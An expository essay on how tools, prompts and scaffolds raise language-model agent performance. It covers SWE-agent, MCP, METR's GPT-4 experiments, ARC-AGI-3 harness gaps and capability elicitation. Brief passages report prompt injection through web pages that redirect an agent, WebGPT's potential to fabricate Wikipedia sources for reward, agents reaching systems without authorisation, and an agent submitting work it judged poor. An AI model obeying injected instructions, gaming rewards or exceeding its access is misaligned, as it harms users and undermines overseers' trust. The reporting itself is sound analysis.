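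In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained specifically for such tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that mixing reasoning with action explains ReAct's performance in the game. It finds that the performance came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, and that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect the results. That fits the evidence that worked examples mostly show a model which of its abilities to use. But the loop is useful even if the reasoning adds little planning ability, because it lets a model respond to what it finds.

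Toolformer, from Meta, made its own training examples. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, gave GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, a handful of examples for each of five tools, including a calculator and a search engine. The model then inserted possible tool calls into a large collection of ordinary text. A program ran the calls and kept only those that made the next words easier to predict, by the rule

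L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ.

Here L⁺ is the model's prediction error when it has the call and its result, and L⁻ is its error without the result, taken as the lower of the errors with no call and with a call but no result. The threshold τ sets how much a call must reduce the error. In a passage that says one temperature is 1.47 times another, dividing the two numbers helps the model predict "1.47", so the call passes. In a passage that mentions 85 patients and 23%, dividing 85 by 23 gives a number that doesn't appear in the passage, so the call fails. Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the text with the remaining calls in place.

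On three sets of mathematics word problems, Toolformer scored 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0%. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%, 10.0% and 19.8%. With tool calls switched off, Toolformer's scores fell to 14.8%, 6.3% and 15.0%, so most of the gain came from the calculator. Davidson and colleagues estimated a compute-equivalent gain above 20 for Toolformer and above 13 for WebGPT, on benchmarks that suited their tools.

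Toolformer was less useful when one call was not enough. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 48.8% against GPT-3's 65.9%, partly because it could not reword a search that had failed. It also could not feed one tool's output into another, because its training data had no examples of this. The method used a lot of text for some tools, with more than a million documents producing only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

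Commercial models soon came with tool use built in. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to recognise when a request needed a tool and to write the call in JSON. Developers no longer had to teach the model a format with examples and hope it would comply. In *OpenAI*, a blog post published the same day, the programmer Simon Willison described the feature as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern.

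Later models learned to combine tools with longer reasoning. According to OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*, o3 and o4-mini were trained to use tools within their chain of thought, which made them better at reasoning about when and how to use tools. The ReAct pattern, like chain of thought, began as a way to prompt existing models, and developers later trained models to follow it.

### Interfaces designed for models

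By 2024, researchers had built agents that could control a computer through a Linux shell, a text interface in which programmers type commands. The shell was designed for people, and *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would do better with an interface designed for them. The test used SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 problems reported in public Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its changes to the code pass the project's tests.

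SWE-agent added a small set of simple commands to the shell. One opened a file and showed up to 100 numbered lines at a time. Another replaced a range of lines and displayed the result, but rejected the edit if it introduced a syntax error. Search commands returned short summaries, or only a suggestion to narrow the search if there were more than 50 matches. When a command produced no output, the scaffold added a message that the command had run successfully, because a blank result could be ambiguous.

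With these commands, GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.47% of the problems. The previous best was 3.8%, from a system that retrieved relevant files and had a model write a fix in one attempt. Yang and colleagues also compared interfaces on a subset of 300 problems. When both agents had a worked demonstration in their prompts, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with SWE-agent and 11.0% with only a shell, a gap of 7 points. Without a demonstration for either agent, the gap was about 9 points. The paper also reports a gap of 10.7 points, which compares SWE-agent with a demonstration to a shell agent without one.

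They also changed parts of the interface one at a time:

| Interface | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| No search command | 15.7% |
| Search that shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| File viewer with 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer with the whole file | 12.7% |
| Full text of all earlier results | 15.0% |

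A difference of 3 points is only nine problems, so the smaller gaps could be partly chance. Code editors often show search matches one by one, and a person stops at the right one. With this kind of display, the model tended to go through every match, which used up its budget or its context window, and it did worse than with no search command at all.

Newer models have made much of this special design unnecessary. The *mini-swe-agent* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes a successor from the same team whose core is about 100 lines of code. It gives the model only a shell, with no special search or editing commands, and doesn't use the models' built-in format for tool calls. It scores above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human reviewers checked for clarity and solvability. GPT-4 Turbo's 11% with a shell was on a different set of problems, so the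 scores aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large must come mostly from better models. SWE-bench now uses this agent to compare language models because such a simple scaffold makes the comparison fair.

Developers of coding agents may therefore need fewer special interfaces as models get better at using software made for people. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) also treats designs like SWE-agent's as transitional, but argues that developers should redesign the software itself so that machines can call it directly. It takes the need for an adapter as a sign that software made for people does not suit the agents that now use it. The success of a plain shell is weaker evidence against redesigning software than it may seem, because a shell already takes text commands. A program that people operate only by clicking is much harder for a model to use.

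### One protocol for many tools

Function calling lets a model request a tool, but a developer still has to connect the tool to the model's scaffold. Suppose there are 10 models, each with its own scaffold, and 50 tools, such as calendars and databases. If every pair needs its own connector, developers have to write 10 × 50 = 500 connectors. If everyone follows one standard, each model and each tool needs only one, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60. An eleventh model would then need one more connector instead of 50.

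Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as an open standard for this purpose in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. Someone who wants to offer a tool writes a small program called an MCP server. When a scaffold connects to it, the server sends a list of its tools, with a name, a description and an input schema for each. The scaffold puts these in the prompt, forwards the model's calls to the server and returns the results. The loop is the same as before, but any scaffold that supports MCP can use the tool.

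The figure of 500 exaggerates the work that MCP saves, because nobody would have bothered to write most of those connectors without it. But MCP also allows some combinations that would not otherwise exist. A museum that uses it to connect its catalogue to one assistant also makes the catalogue available to many others, and to stronger models not yet trained. Someone who writes a connector for a modest purpose can therefore add to what future systems can do.

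### Using a screen and mouse

Many programs have no API or MCP server, only windows and buttons. In computer use, the scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model writes an action, such as clicking at given coordinates or typing text. The scaffold carries out the action and sends the model a new screenshot. This is the same loop as before, except that some of the results are images.

Yang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models could not yet see well enough to operate graphical programs directly. Anthropic released a test version of computer use in October of that year, and OpenAI added it to its developer tools in March 2025. Researchers have since trained models for computer use, often in ways that resemble WebGPT's training. *CUA-SWE* (2026) describes several projects, including UI-TARS, which learns to act from screenshots, and OpenCUA, which provides demonstrations of computer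 use and models trained on them.

An agent can also use web pages without relying on screenshots. *BrowserAgent* (2025) describes an agent that works on the original pages through browser actions such as scrolling, clicking and typing, whereas some earlier web agents depended on extra tools that converted pages into fixed text. The agent also stores important conclusions so that it can use them later in a long task. It achieved competitive results on several question-answering tasks with much less training data than Search-R1, one of those earlier agents.

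Many coding tests check only the code, but a developer usually also opens the program to see whether it behaves correctly. The tasks in *CUA-SWE* include both programming and computer use, and automatic tests check the code and the behaviour of the finished software.

Operating a screen gives a model access to almost any program a person can use, but it usually takes more steps than calling an API, and each extra step is another chance for a mistake. A scaffold with a booking API may need one call to reserve a train seat, while an agent on the railway's website has to fill in the stations, choose a date and close a notice about cookies.

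### Where tool use breaks

Some failures start with the description of the tool. OpenAI's guide suggests asking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the information given to the model. If the intern would have questions, the answers belong in the prompt. Poor design can also allow avoidable mistakes. A lamp function with separate inputs for "on" and "off" allows a call that sets both to true, which a single input with two options would prevent. The guide also advises developers not to ask the model for information the program already has. If the user has just selected an order from a menu, the program can fill in the order number itself.

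Giving a model too many tools can reduce its accuracy, even if each tool has a good description. OpenAI recommends starting a turn with fewer than 20, though it calls this a soft suggestion. Newer models can search a larger collection and load only the tools they need. Selective loading matters more as standards like MCP make tools easier to add.

Long outputs also cause trouble. A person can skip a page of irrelevant search results, but a model has to process all of it, and the extra text can distract it from the relevant parts. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the score was lower when the model saw the whole file or only 30 lines than when it saw 100 lines. The best length depends on the task and probably on the model.

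During a long task, earlier results may no longer fit in the context window. SWE-agent shortened all but the last five results to one line each, and did better than when it kept the full text. WebGPT replaced its whole input with a summary at every step. But the discarded text may include something the model needs 20 steps later, and the model then has to find it again or guess. The simpler mini-SWE-agent keeps everything, perhaps because newer models handle long inputs better.

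A tool's output can also contain instructions. If an agent reads a web page that tells it to email a file to a stranger, the model may follow the page instead of the user. OpenAI warned about this kind of attack when it released function calling, and advised developers to use information only from trusted tools and to ask users before any action with real consequences. The first recommendation is hard for developers to follow if their agent has to read the open web.

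Small error rates also compound over a long task. If all n steps of a task must work, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step task therefore succeeds about 36% of the time when each step is 95% reliable, and about 82% of the time when each step is 99% reliable.

| Reliability of each step | 20 steps succeed | 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
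| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An improvement that looks small in a chatbot can therefore make a big difference to an agent. If a safety team reduces a model's errors from 5% of steps to 1%, even if it only wanted to make the model more trustworthy, the model's success rate more than doubles on a 20-step task and rises from almost zero to about a third on a 100-step task.

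Real agents don't fit the formula exactly, because they can notice mistakes and try again. Suppose each step works 95% of the time, and the agent detects 80% of its failures and can retry each of those once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 98.8%, and the 20-step task succeeds about 79% of the time instead of 36%. Tools that help an agent detect its failures, such as a test runner or a syntax check, can therefore be very valuable.

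Errors can also make further errors more likely. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, an attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%. Some of the drop is probably because harder problems produce more failed edits. But a failed edit also leaves the model with a confusing history, and repeated failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved problems the researchers examined. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. Yang and colleagues therefore doubted that a bigger budget would have helped much.

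### What access changes

If a chatbot wrongly writes that a customer is owed a refund, someone still has to read the message and decide whether to pay. If the model can call a refund tool and the scaffold doesn't require confirmation, the same mistake costs money immediately. The model can do more with the tool, though its knowledge and skill haven't changed. How much more it can do depends on the tools and permissions the developer provides.

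WebGPT could only search and follow links in its browser, not fill in forms. Nakano and colleagues, who built it, pointed out that with forms it could have edited Wikipedia to create a source that supported its answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably have rewarded this if the model had happened to try it. They judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low, but argued that developers should require stronger evidence of safety before giving more capable models access to the web, even during training. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their agents had reached real systems without authorisation.

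## How much prompts, tools and scaffolds add

If a search tool adds seven points on one benchmark and a better prompt adds four on another, it is hard to say which helped more, because points may be much harder to gain on the second benchmark. Compute-equivalent gain makes the two comparable by expressing each as the multiple of training compute that would produce the same improvement.

Davidson and colleagues measure the benefit of an enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain. They score a model trained with compute C, first without the enhancement and then with it. They then estimate C′, the training compute a model of the same family would need to reach the higher score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

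Suppose every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on some benchmark, and a search tool adds 7. The tool is worth seven-tenths of a tenfold step, which comes to

10^(7/10) = 10^0.7 ≈ 5 times the compute.

The same 7 points are equivalent to very different increases in compute on other benchmarks. If tenfold compute adds 20 points, they are equivalent to 10^0.35, or about 2.2 times the compute. If it adds only 2 points, they are equivalent to 10^3.5, or about 3,200 times the compute. A huge compute-equivalent gain may therefore mean that a technique is powerful, or that scale does little for the task.

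Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results, not new experiments. They looked for small models that beat larger ones with the help of an enhancement. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, for example, chain of thought improved the 62-billion-weight version of PaLM more than increasing its size to 540 billion weights did. Google trained both versions on the same amount of text, so training compute was proportional to size, and the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of about 540/62, or roughly 9. Many of the estimates are only lower bounds, because the published results included no unenhanced model that matched the enhanced one.

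### Five kinds of enhancement

The survey covers tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (producing several answers and selecting one) and data (making better material for fine-tuning). These are some of its estimates:

| Kind | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
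| Tools | RETRO, which looks up similar text in a database | About 43 on one text-prediction test; almost none on two other tests | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 times |
| Prompting | Worked examples | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests; about 2 on two other tests | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | Over 9 on several tests; less on others | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
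| Solution choice | Verifier that picks from 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Solution choice | Selection methods in AlphaCode, a programming system | About 6 on coding | 0.45% | Under 2 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on cleaned technical text | About 5 on science and engineering; over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| Data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
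| Data | InstructGPT, OpenAI's early use of RLHF on GPT-3 | Over 3,900 on following instructions; over 130 on some language tests; none on many others | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues write that some enhancements give gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. These costs exclude human labour. A few techniques cost more than 1%, and the highest figure in the survey is 10%, for cleaned technical text.

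The survey probably overstates the gains somewhat. Researchers usually test their own techniques where they expect them to work, and the survey had to rely on their published results. Most of the models were also from GPT-3's generation, before developers routinely trained models to reason and use tools. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate for chain of thought with more recent models, they found smaller gains.

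For some scaffolds, the compute-equivalent gain can't be estimated. One project connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, and the agent searched for procedures, wrote code for a liquid-handling robot and synthesised several substances. No amount of training compute would let a language model do the physical work without the equipment.

The measure also leaves out the cost of running the enhanced system. A verifier that is affordable for someone solving one hard problem may be too expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day. The running cost matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a model can be made to do something dangerous once.

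### Why the gains cannot simply be multiplied

Most enhancements improve a model at particular tasks, while more training compute tends to improve it at nearly everything. Toolformer, for example, gained a lot from its calculator but nothing significant from its translation tool. So an enhancement can improve a model's score on one benchmark as much as 20 times the training compute would, without making the system equal overall to one trained with that much compute.

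Multiplying gains can give the wrong total even on a single benchmark. In the earlier example, tenfold compute adds 10 points. Suppose that a calculator and a verifier each add 7 points on their own. Each is equivalent to about 5 times the compute, so multiplying gives 25 times, or 14 points. That is right only if the two fix different mistakes. If the verifier mostly rejects the arithmetic slips that the calculator prevents, the pair might add only 8 points, equivalent to about 6 times the compute. And a model that already scores 90% can't gain 14 points, because only 10 are left.

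Enhancements can also strengthen one another. For instance, an agent gets more out of a second attempt if it can run tests. Combining cleaned technical text with majority voting produced a gain above 2,000 on two mathematics benchmarks, compared with one above 67 for cleaned text alone. Both figures are lower bounds, so their ratio doesn't measure how much voting contributed.

### GPT-4 before and after its post-training

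Adding enhancements one at a time to a single model gives a cleaner comparison. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems can act on their own, did this with GPT-4 in March 2024. OpenAI gave METR access to the base model and two released versions.

METR assembled 195 moderately easy tasks in 12 families. For example, an agent had to repair a faulty server, build a small website to a specification, or estimate an unusual quantity without the internet. Question-answering and reasoning tasks made up about 60% of the weighted score. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents. Each agent could process up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR expected to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed.

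The first scaffold was a short loop that let the model run shell commands and Python code. With it, the base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2 percentage points), even when its prompt included a demonstration of how an agent behaves. GPT-4 as OpenAI released it in June 2023 succeeded on 30% (±6 points). OpenAI's post-training thus added about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

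METR then tried to improve on the 30% success rate. It switched to OpenAI's function calling, adjusted the prompts and added tools for editing files, browsing and looking at images. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. The success rate reached 38%, give or take 6 percentage points, but the difference from 30% was not statistically significant.

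The experiment is much better evidence about OpenAI's step than about METR's. OpenAI's rise from 5% to 30% is far too large to be chance, but METR's further 8 points could be mostly noise or a real improvement of about a quarter in the number of tasks solved. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

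METR also said its estimates could be too high. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% may understate what that model could do. For some task families, it first checked that an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one task, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. The estimates could also be too low, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API, without full access to the weights, and didn't try obvious techniques such as fine-tuning on human demonstrations. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 less on dangerous tasks than on ordinary ones like these, which would leave more room for improvement on dangerous tasks.

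A scaffold can also make a model perform worse. METR ran the same model in two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, and it did noticeably worse in both than in METR's short loop.

### What the scaffold is compared with

Two years later, developers had put far more work into scaffolds. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex surround a model with long instructions, to-do lists and specialised tools. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, argued that much of the progress in coding during 2025 had come from these programs rather than from better models. It criticised METR for testing models only in METR's own scaffolds, but now carries a correction because METR had tested both products.

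In February 2026, METR compared the time horizons of two models, each run in two different scaffolds. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks on which the model has a 50% chance of success. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple ReAct loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model advise on strategy, propose actions and rate the proposals before one action goes ahead.

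To allow for chance, METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe, METR's scaffold, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary result.

METR's tasks may not suit these products. People use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the work and answering questions, but in METR's tests the agents work alone. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended a run by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed its four-step plan, found that the solution was poor and submitted it anyway. The measurement is also too coarse to rule out a moderate advantage. METR thought that small changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up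 early, might help them moderately.

Readers of the forum post found the result surprising, since other tests show big differences between scaffolds. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT found such differences in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models, typically with both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to the specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that advances in AI methods cut the price of a given performance about tenfold each year, so the switch was worth roughly two years of such progress.

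They also tried to work out whether models or scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy. They first predicted accuracy from price and benchmark, then added either the model or the scaffold as a predictor. Adding the scaffold improved the prediction more. This suggests that scaffolds explained more of the variation, but most of them appear on only one benchmark, which makes their effects hard to separate from those of the benchmark. The specialised scaffolds also may not work well elsewhere.

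The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The leaderboard's general scaffold makes the model write Python code for every action, including a web search, while METR compared Claude Code with loops that already suited METR's tasks. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. This may be partly because the general scaffold was a weaker baseline there than METR's ReAct loop was on METR's tasks. Gundlach and colleagues concede that their results depend on the choice of baseline, and that many scaffolds would have looked far better against one without tools.

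### One model under two harnesses

Differences in baseline also explain much of a result from September 2026, when OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports both scores, which ARC Prize published on the same day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The score depends on whether a system finishes and on how many actions it takes compared with people.

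The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own system for managing long tasks, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare them row by row:

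| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The better result is also cheaper in every row. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast.

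OpenAI had found the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained why the model did so badly at the games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning through a task, and to continue from a summary when the history grows too long. Enabling both features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

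OpenAI had an interest in a test that made its model look better, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation. The Provider Adapter gave Astra working conditions like those of its training, without telling it anything about the games. Much of the apparent gain from the Provider Adapter is really a loss caused by the Standard harness. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it puts every company's models under the same conditions, but a business that wants to use Astra would learn more from the Provider Adapter score.

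Mixing the two harnesses exaggerates progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) acknowledges that TNW, like many other outlets, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's best score in that harness was 62.7%. Switching from Sol to Astra within the Standard harness therefore added about 55 points, and moving Astra to the other harness added at least 36 more.

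### Scaffolds that help some models and not others

If training determines which scaffold suits a model, the same scaffold should help some models more than others. Gundlach and colleagues found that a specialised research scaffold made some models more accurate and others less accurate on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On ScienceAgentBench, a scientific programming benchmark, a scaffold that had models debug their own code helped all of them.

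*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) examined the question in a controlled experiment by an independent researcher. Five models each attempted 139 GAIA questions three times in each of three scaffolds. The first scaffold was a ReAct loop, the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a complete plan before it could use any tools. Starace published the predictions before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards.

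On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. These figures count crashed runs as wrong, and an error in Anthropic's API had caused many crashes in the two planning scaffolds. When Starace left out the runs affected by the error, the gap for Opus grew to 28 points, because it scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's gap stayed the same. However, leaving out crashed runs could make the planning scaffolds look better than they are if the error occurred more often on difficult questions.

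The 28 points also reflect differences in tools, not only in how the scaffolds organise the work. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, which leaves out the affected runs, these two scaffolds multiplied Opus's odds of success by similar amounts, about 3.3 and 3.6, so the tools they shared may account for much of the difference. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to save money, and a model that reasons before it acts might depend less on a scaffold that makes it plan.

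Starace predicted that better models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. Among the three Claude models, this held on the easier questions once the affected runs were left out. It did not hold on the harder questions, where Opus, the strongest model, had the largest gap between scaffolds. Which company made the model seemed to matter more than how strong the model was. On the harder questions, the planner, actor and rater clearly beat the ReAct loop for Claude models, but not for GPT-5.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

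### Room to improve

A model that already does well has less to gain. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for weaker ones. The tests measured theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. A typical question might be where Anna will look for her keys if someone moved them while she was out. Each strong model received a small labelled sample of the questions, improved its scaffold over several rounds and then submitted the scaffold for a test on unseen questions.

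With a plain prompt, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.488 on a scale where 1 means every answer is correct. Over 57 runs with different scaffolds, it averaged 0.763, a gain of 0.275, and it beat its plain-prompt score in every run. The best of these scaffolds, written by GPT-5.5, brought it to 0.912. A scaffold designed by people did better still, at 0.939. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, scored 0.619 without a scaffold, so a good scaffold raised the score more here than switching to the stronger model.

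Much of the improvement came from ordinary programming. All 57 scaffolds made sure that a program could read the model's answers, and nearly all handled each type of question separately. About half included code that solved some questions by fixed rules. On BigToM, a test whose questions usually depend on whether a character saw something change, the scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 got every answer right. When code works out the answer, the whole system improves, but the language model may not have become any better at understanding beliefs. Few real tasks are regular enough for code to solve this way. On another of the four tests, which involves several people with beliefs about one another's goals, the scaffolds left almost all the work to the model.

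Gemini-3.5-flash started at 0.761 and gained an average of only 0.110. Nearly all of that came from BigToM, where it had scored about 0.49 without help. Its average fell from 0.82 to 0.77 on questions about nested beliefs, and from 0.98 to 0.96 on the test with several people. Qian and colleagues call the general pattern a headroom law, because gains correlated at 0.75 with the room left above the starting score. Part of that correlation is automatic, since a model that starts at 0.98 can't gain more than 0.02. The losses are more informative, because they show that instructions that help a weak model can lower a stronger model's scores.

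How much tools and prompts add depends on more than how much room a model has to improve. GPT-4 failed on 70% of METR's tasks in 2024, yet months of work on tools and prompts produced no clear gain. Those tasks varied too much for a program to solve by fixed rules, and OpenAI had already trained the model to follow instructions and call tools. In the theory-of-mind experiments, by contrast, the strong models had labelled examples from the tests their scaffolds would be run on, and could look for patterns in each test.

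### Forecasting the gains

This variation makes it hard to predict how much better existing models will become. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with SaferAI, which assesses risks from AI models, tried to extend the survey by Davidson and colleagues to estimate a trend over time. They produced only very rough estimates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. The biggest gaps they identified included data on how well enhancements combine and how much they improve results on tests of dangerous abilities.

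*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation that others can check. The work came from Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, and MATS, a research training programme. For low elicitation, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a shell, Python and a file editor. For high elicitation, they added the best scores that other groups had published. The difference was already large on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

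They first fitted a straight line to the ratings that people had given the leading models in blind comparisons, to predict how good later models would be. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve that converted those ratings into benchmark scores. They predicted that by January 2026, agents with low elicitation would solve 54% of the problems and the best agents would solve 87%. They warned that both figures might be too low, because the method did not account for the new reasoning models, which use more compute for each answer.

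The best agents fell short of the forecast. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the top accuracy on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. The lower forecast was probably too low, since even the shell-only mini-SWE-agent has scored above 74%. Mini-SWE-agent is not quite the scaffold Pimpale and colleagues used, but its score suggests that the gap was less than ten points, rather than the 33 they expected. By then, developers had trained their models on this kind of work, which left less for an elaborate scaffold to add.

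Flaws in the benchmark may have kept the best agents below 87%. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would stop relying on the benchmark and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had audited the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. These flawed problems were at least 16% of the benchmark, so even an agent that always wrote correct code might have scored below 87%. Models had also seen some of the problems and their solutions in training, which raises scores.

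Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, now labels SWE-bench Verified as flawed. It made major improvements to its scaffold for the benchmark in February 2026. Unless it retested the older models, differences between its scores from before and after that month reflect both better models and a better scaffold.

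## The limits of elicitation

A model that still fails a task after months of work on prompts and tools may lack the ability, in which case no prompt will help and the model needs further training. Or the testers may have missed the input that brings the ability out. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second, someone else could still get the model to do the task.

### Revealing and teaching

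Few people define what it means for a model to have an ability, but *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) gives an informal definition. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it respond well on those inputs, and a prompt is reasonable only if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, if the task is to translate single French words into English, it would be reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste in a French–English dictionary, because the model could then look the words up.

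Fine-tuning makes this harder to judge, because training examples can work like the request to imitate a translator or like the dictionary, and the score rises either way. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the type of training doesn't settle the matter, since both fine-tuning on written examples and reinforcement learning could reveal abilities or create them. The paper counts a gain as elicitation if training only makes a model more reliable at things it could already reach, and as creation if training expands what the model can reach.

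Someone with a few examples and a small budget may be able to bring out an ability a model already has. Teaching a model something new takes more data and computing power, so fewer people can do it.

### Measuring the difference in bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) proposes to distinguish revealing a capability from teaching one by how much information a model absorbs in training. The calculation starts with the model's error on each correct answer, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. The error is 2 bits at a probability of 1/4, 1 bit at 1/2, and zero at certainty.

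The researcher records this error for every training example just before the model learns from it. After training, the researcher measures the finished model's average error on examples it has never seen. The excess description length (EDL) is then

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the error on training example i, n is the number of examples and L is the finished model's average error on new ones. In other words, EDL adds up how much worse the model did along the way than it does at the end.

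Two models can both start with an error of 2 bits per example and finish at 0.2, yet have very different EDLs. If the first drops to 0.2 after three examples, its EDL is 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 bits. If the second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 0.9 bits, its EDL is about 900 bits. The first apparently only had to identify the task, while the second had to learn how to do it.

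The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports experiments with several model families on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for the model to reach a large share of its best performance.

When a model already has an ability, each further example adds less than the one before, but if it lacks the ability, each example can add more than the last for a while, because the model can't generalise until it has seen enough of the task's parts. Donoway and colleagues compare this to collecting a set of coupons. If a task involves 100 concepts and each example shows one at random, seeing all of them takes about 519 examples on average.

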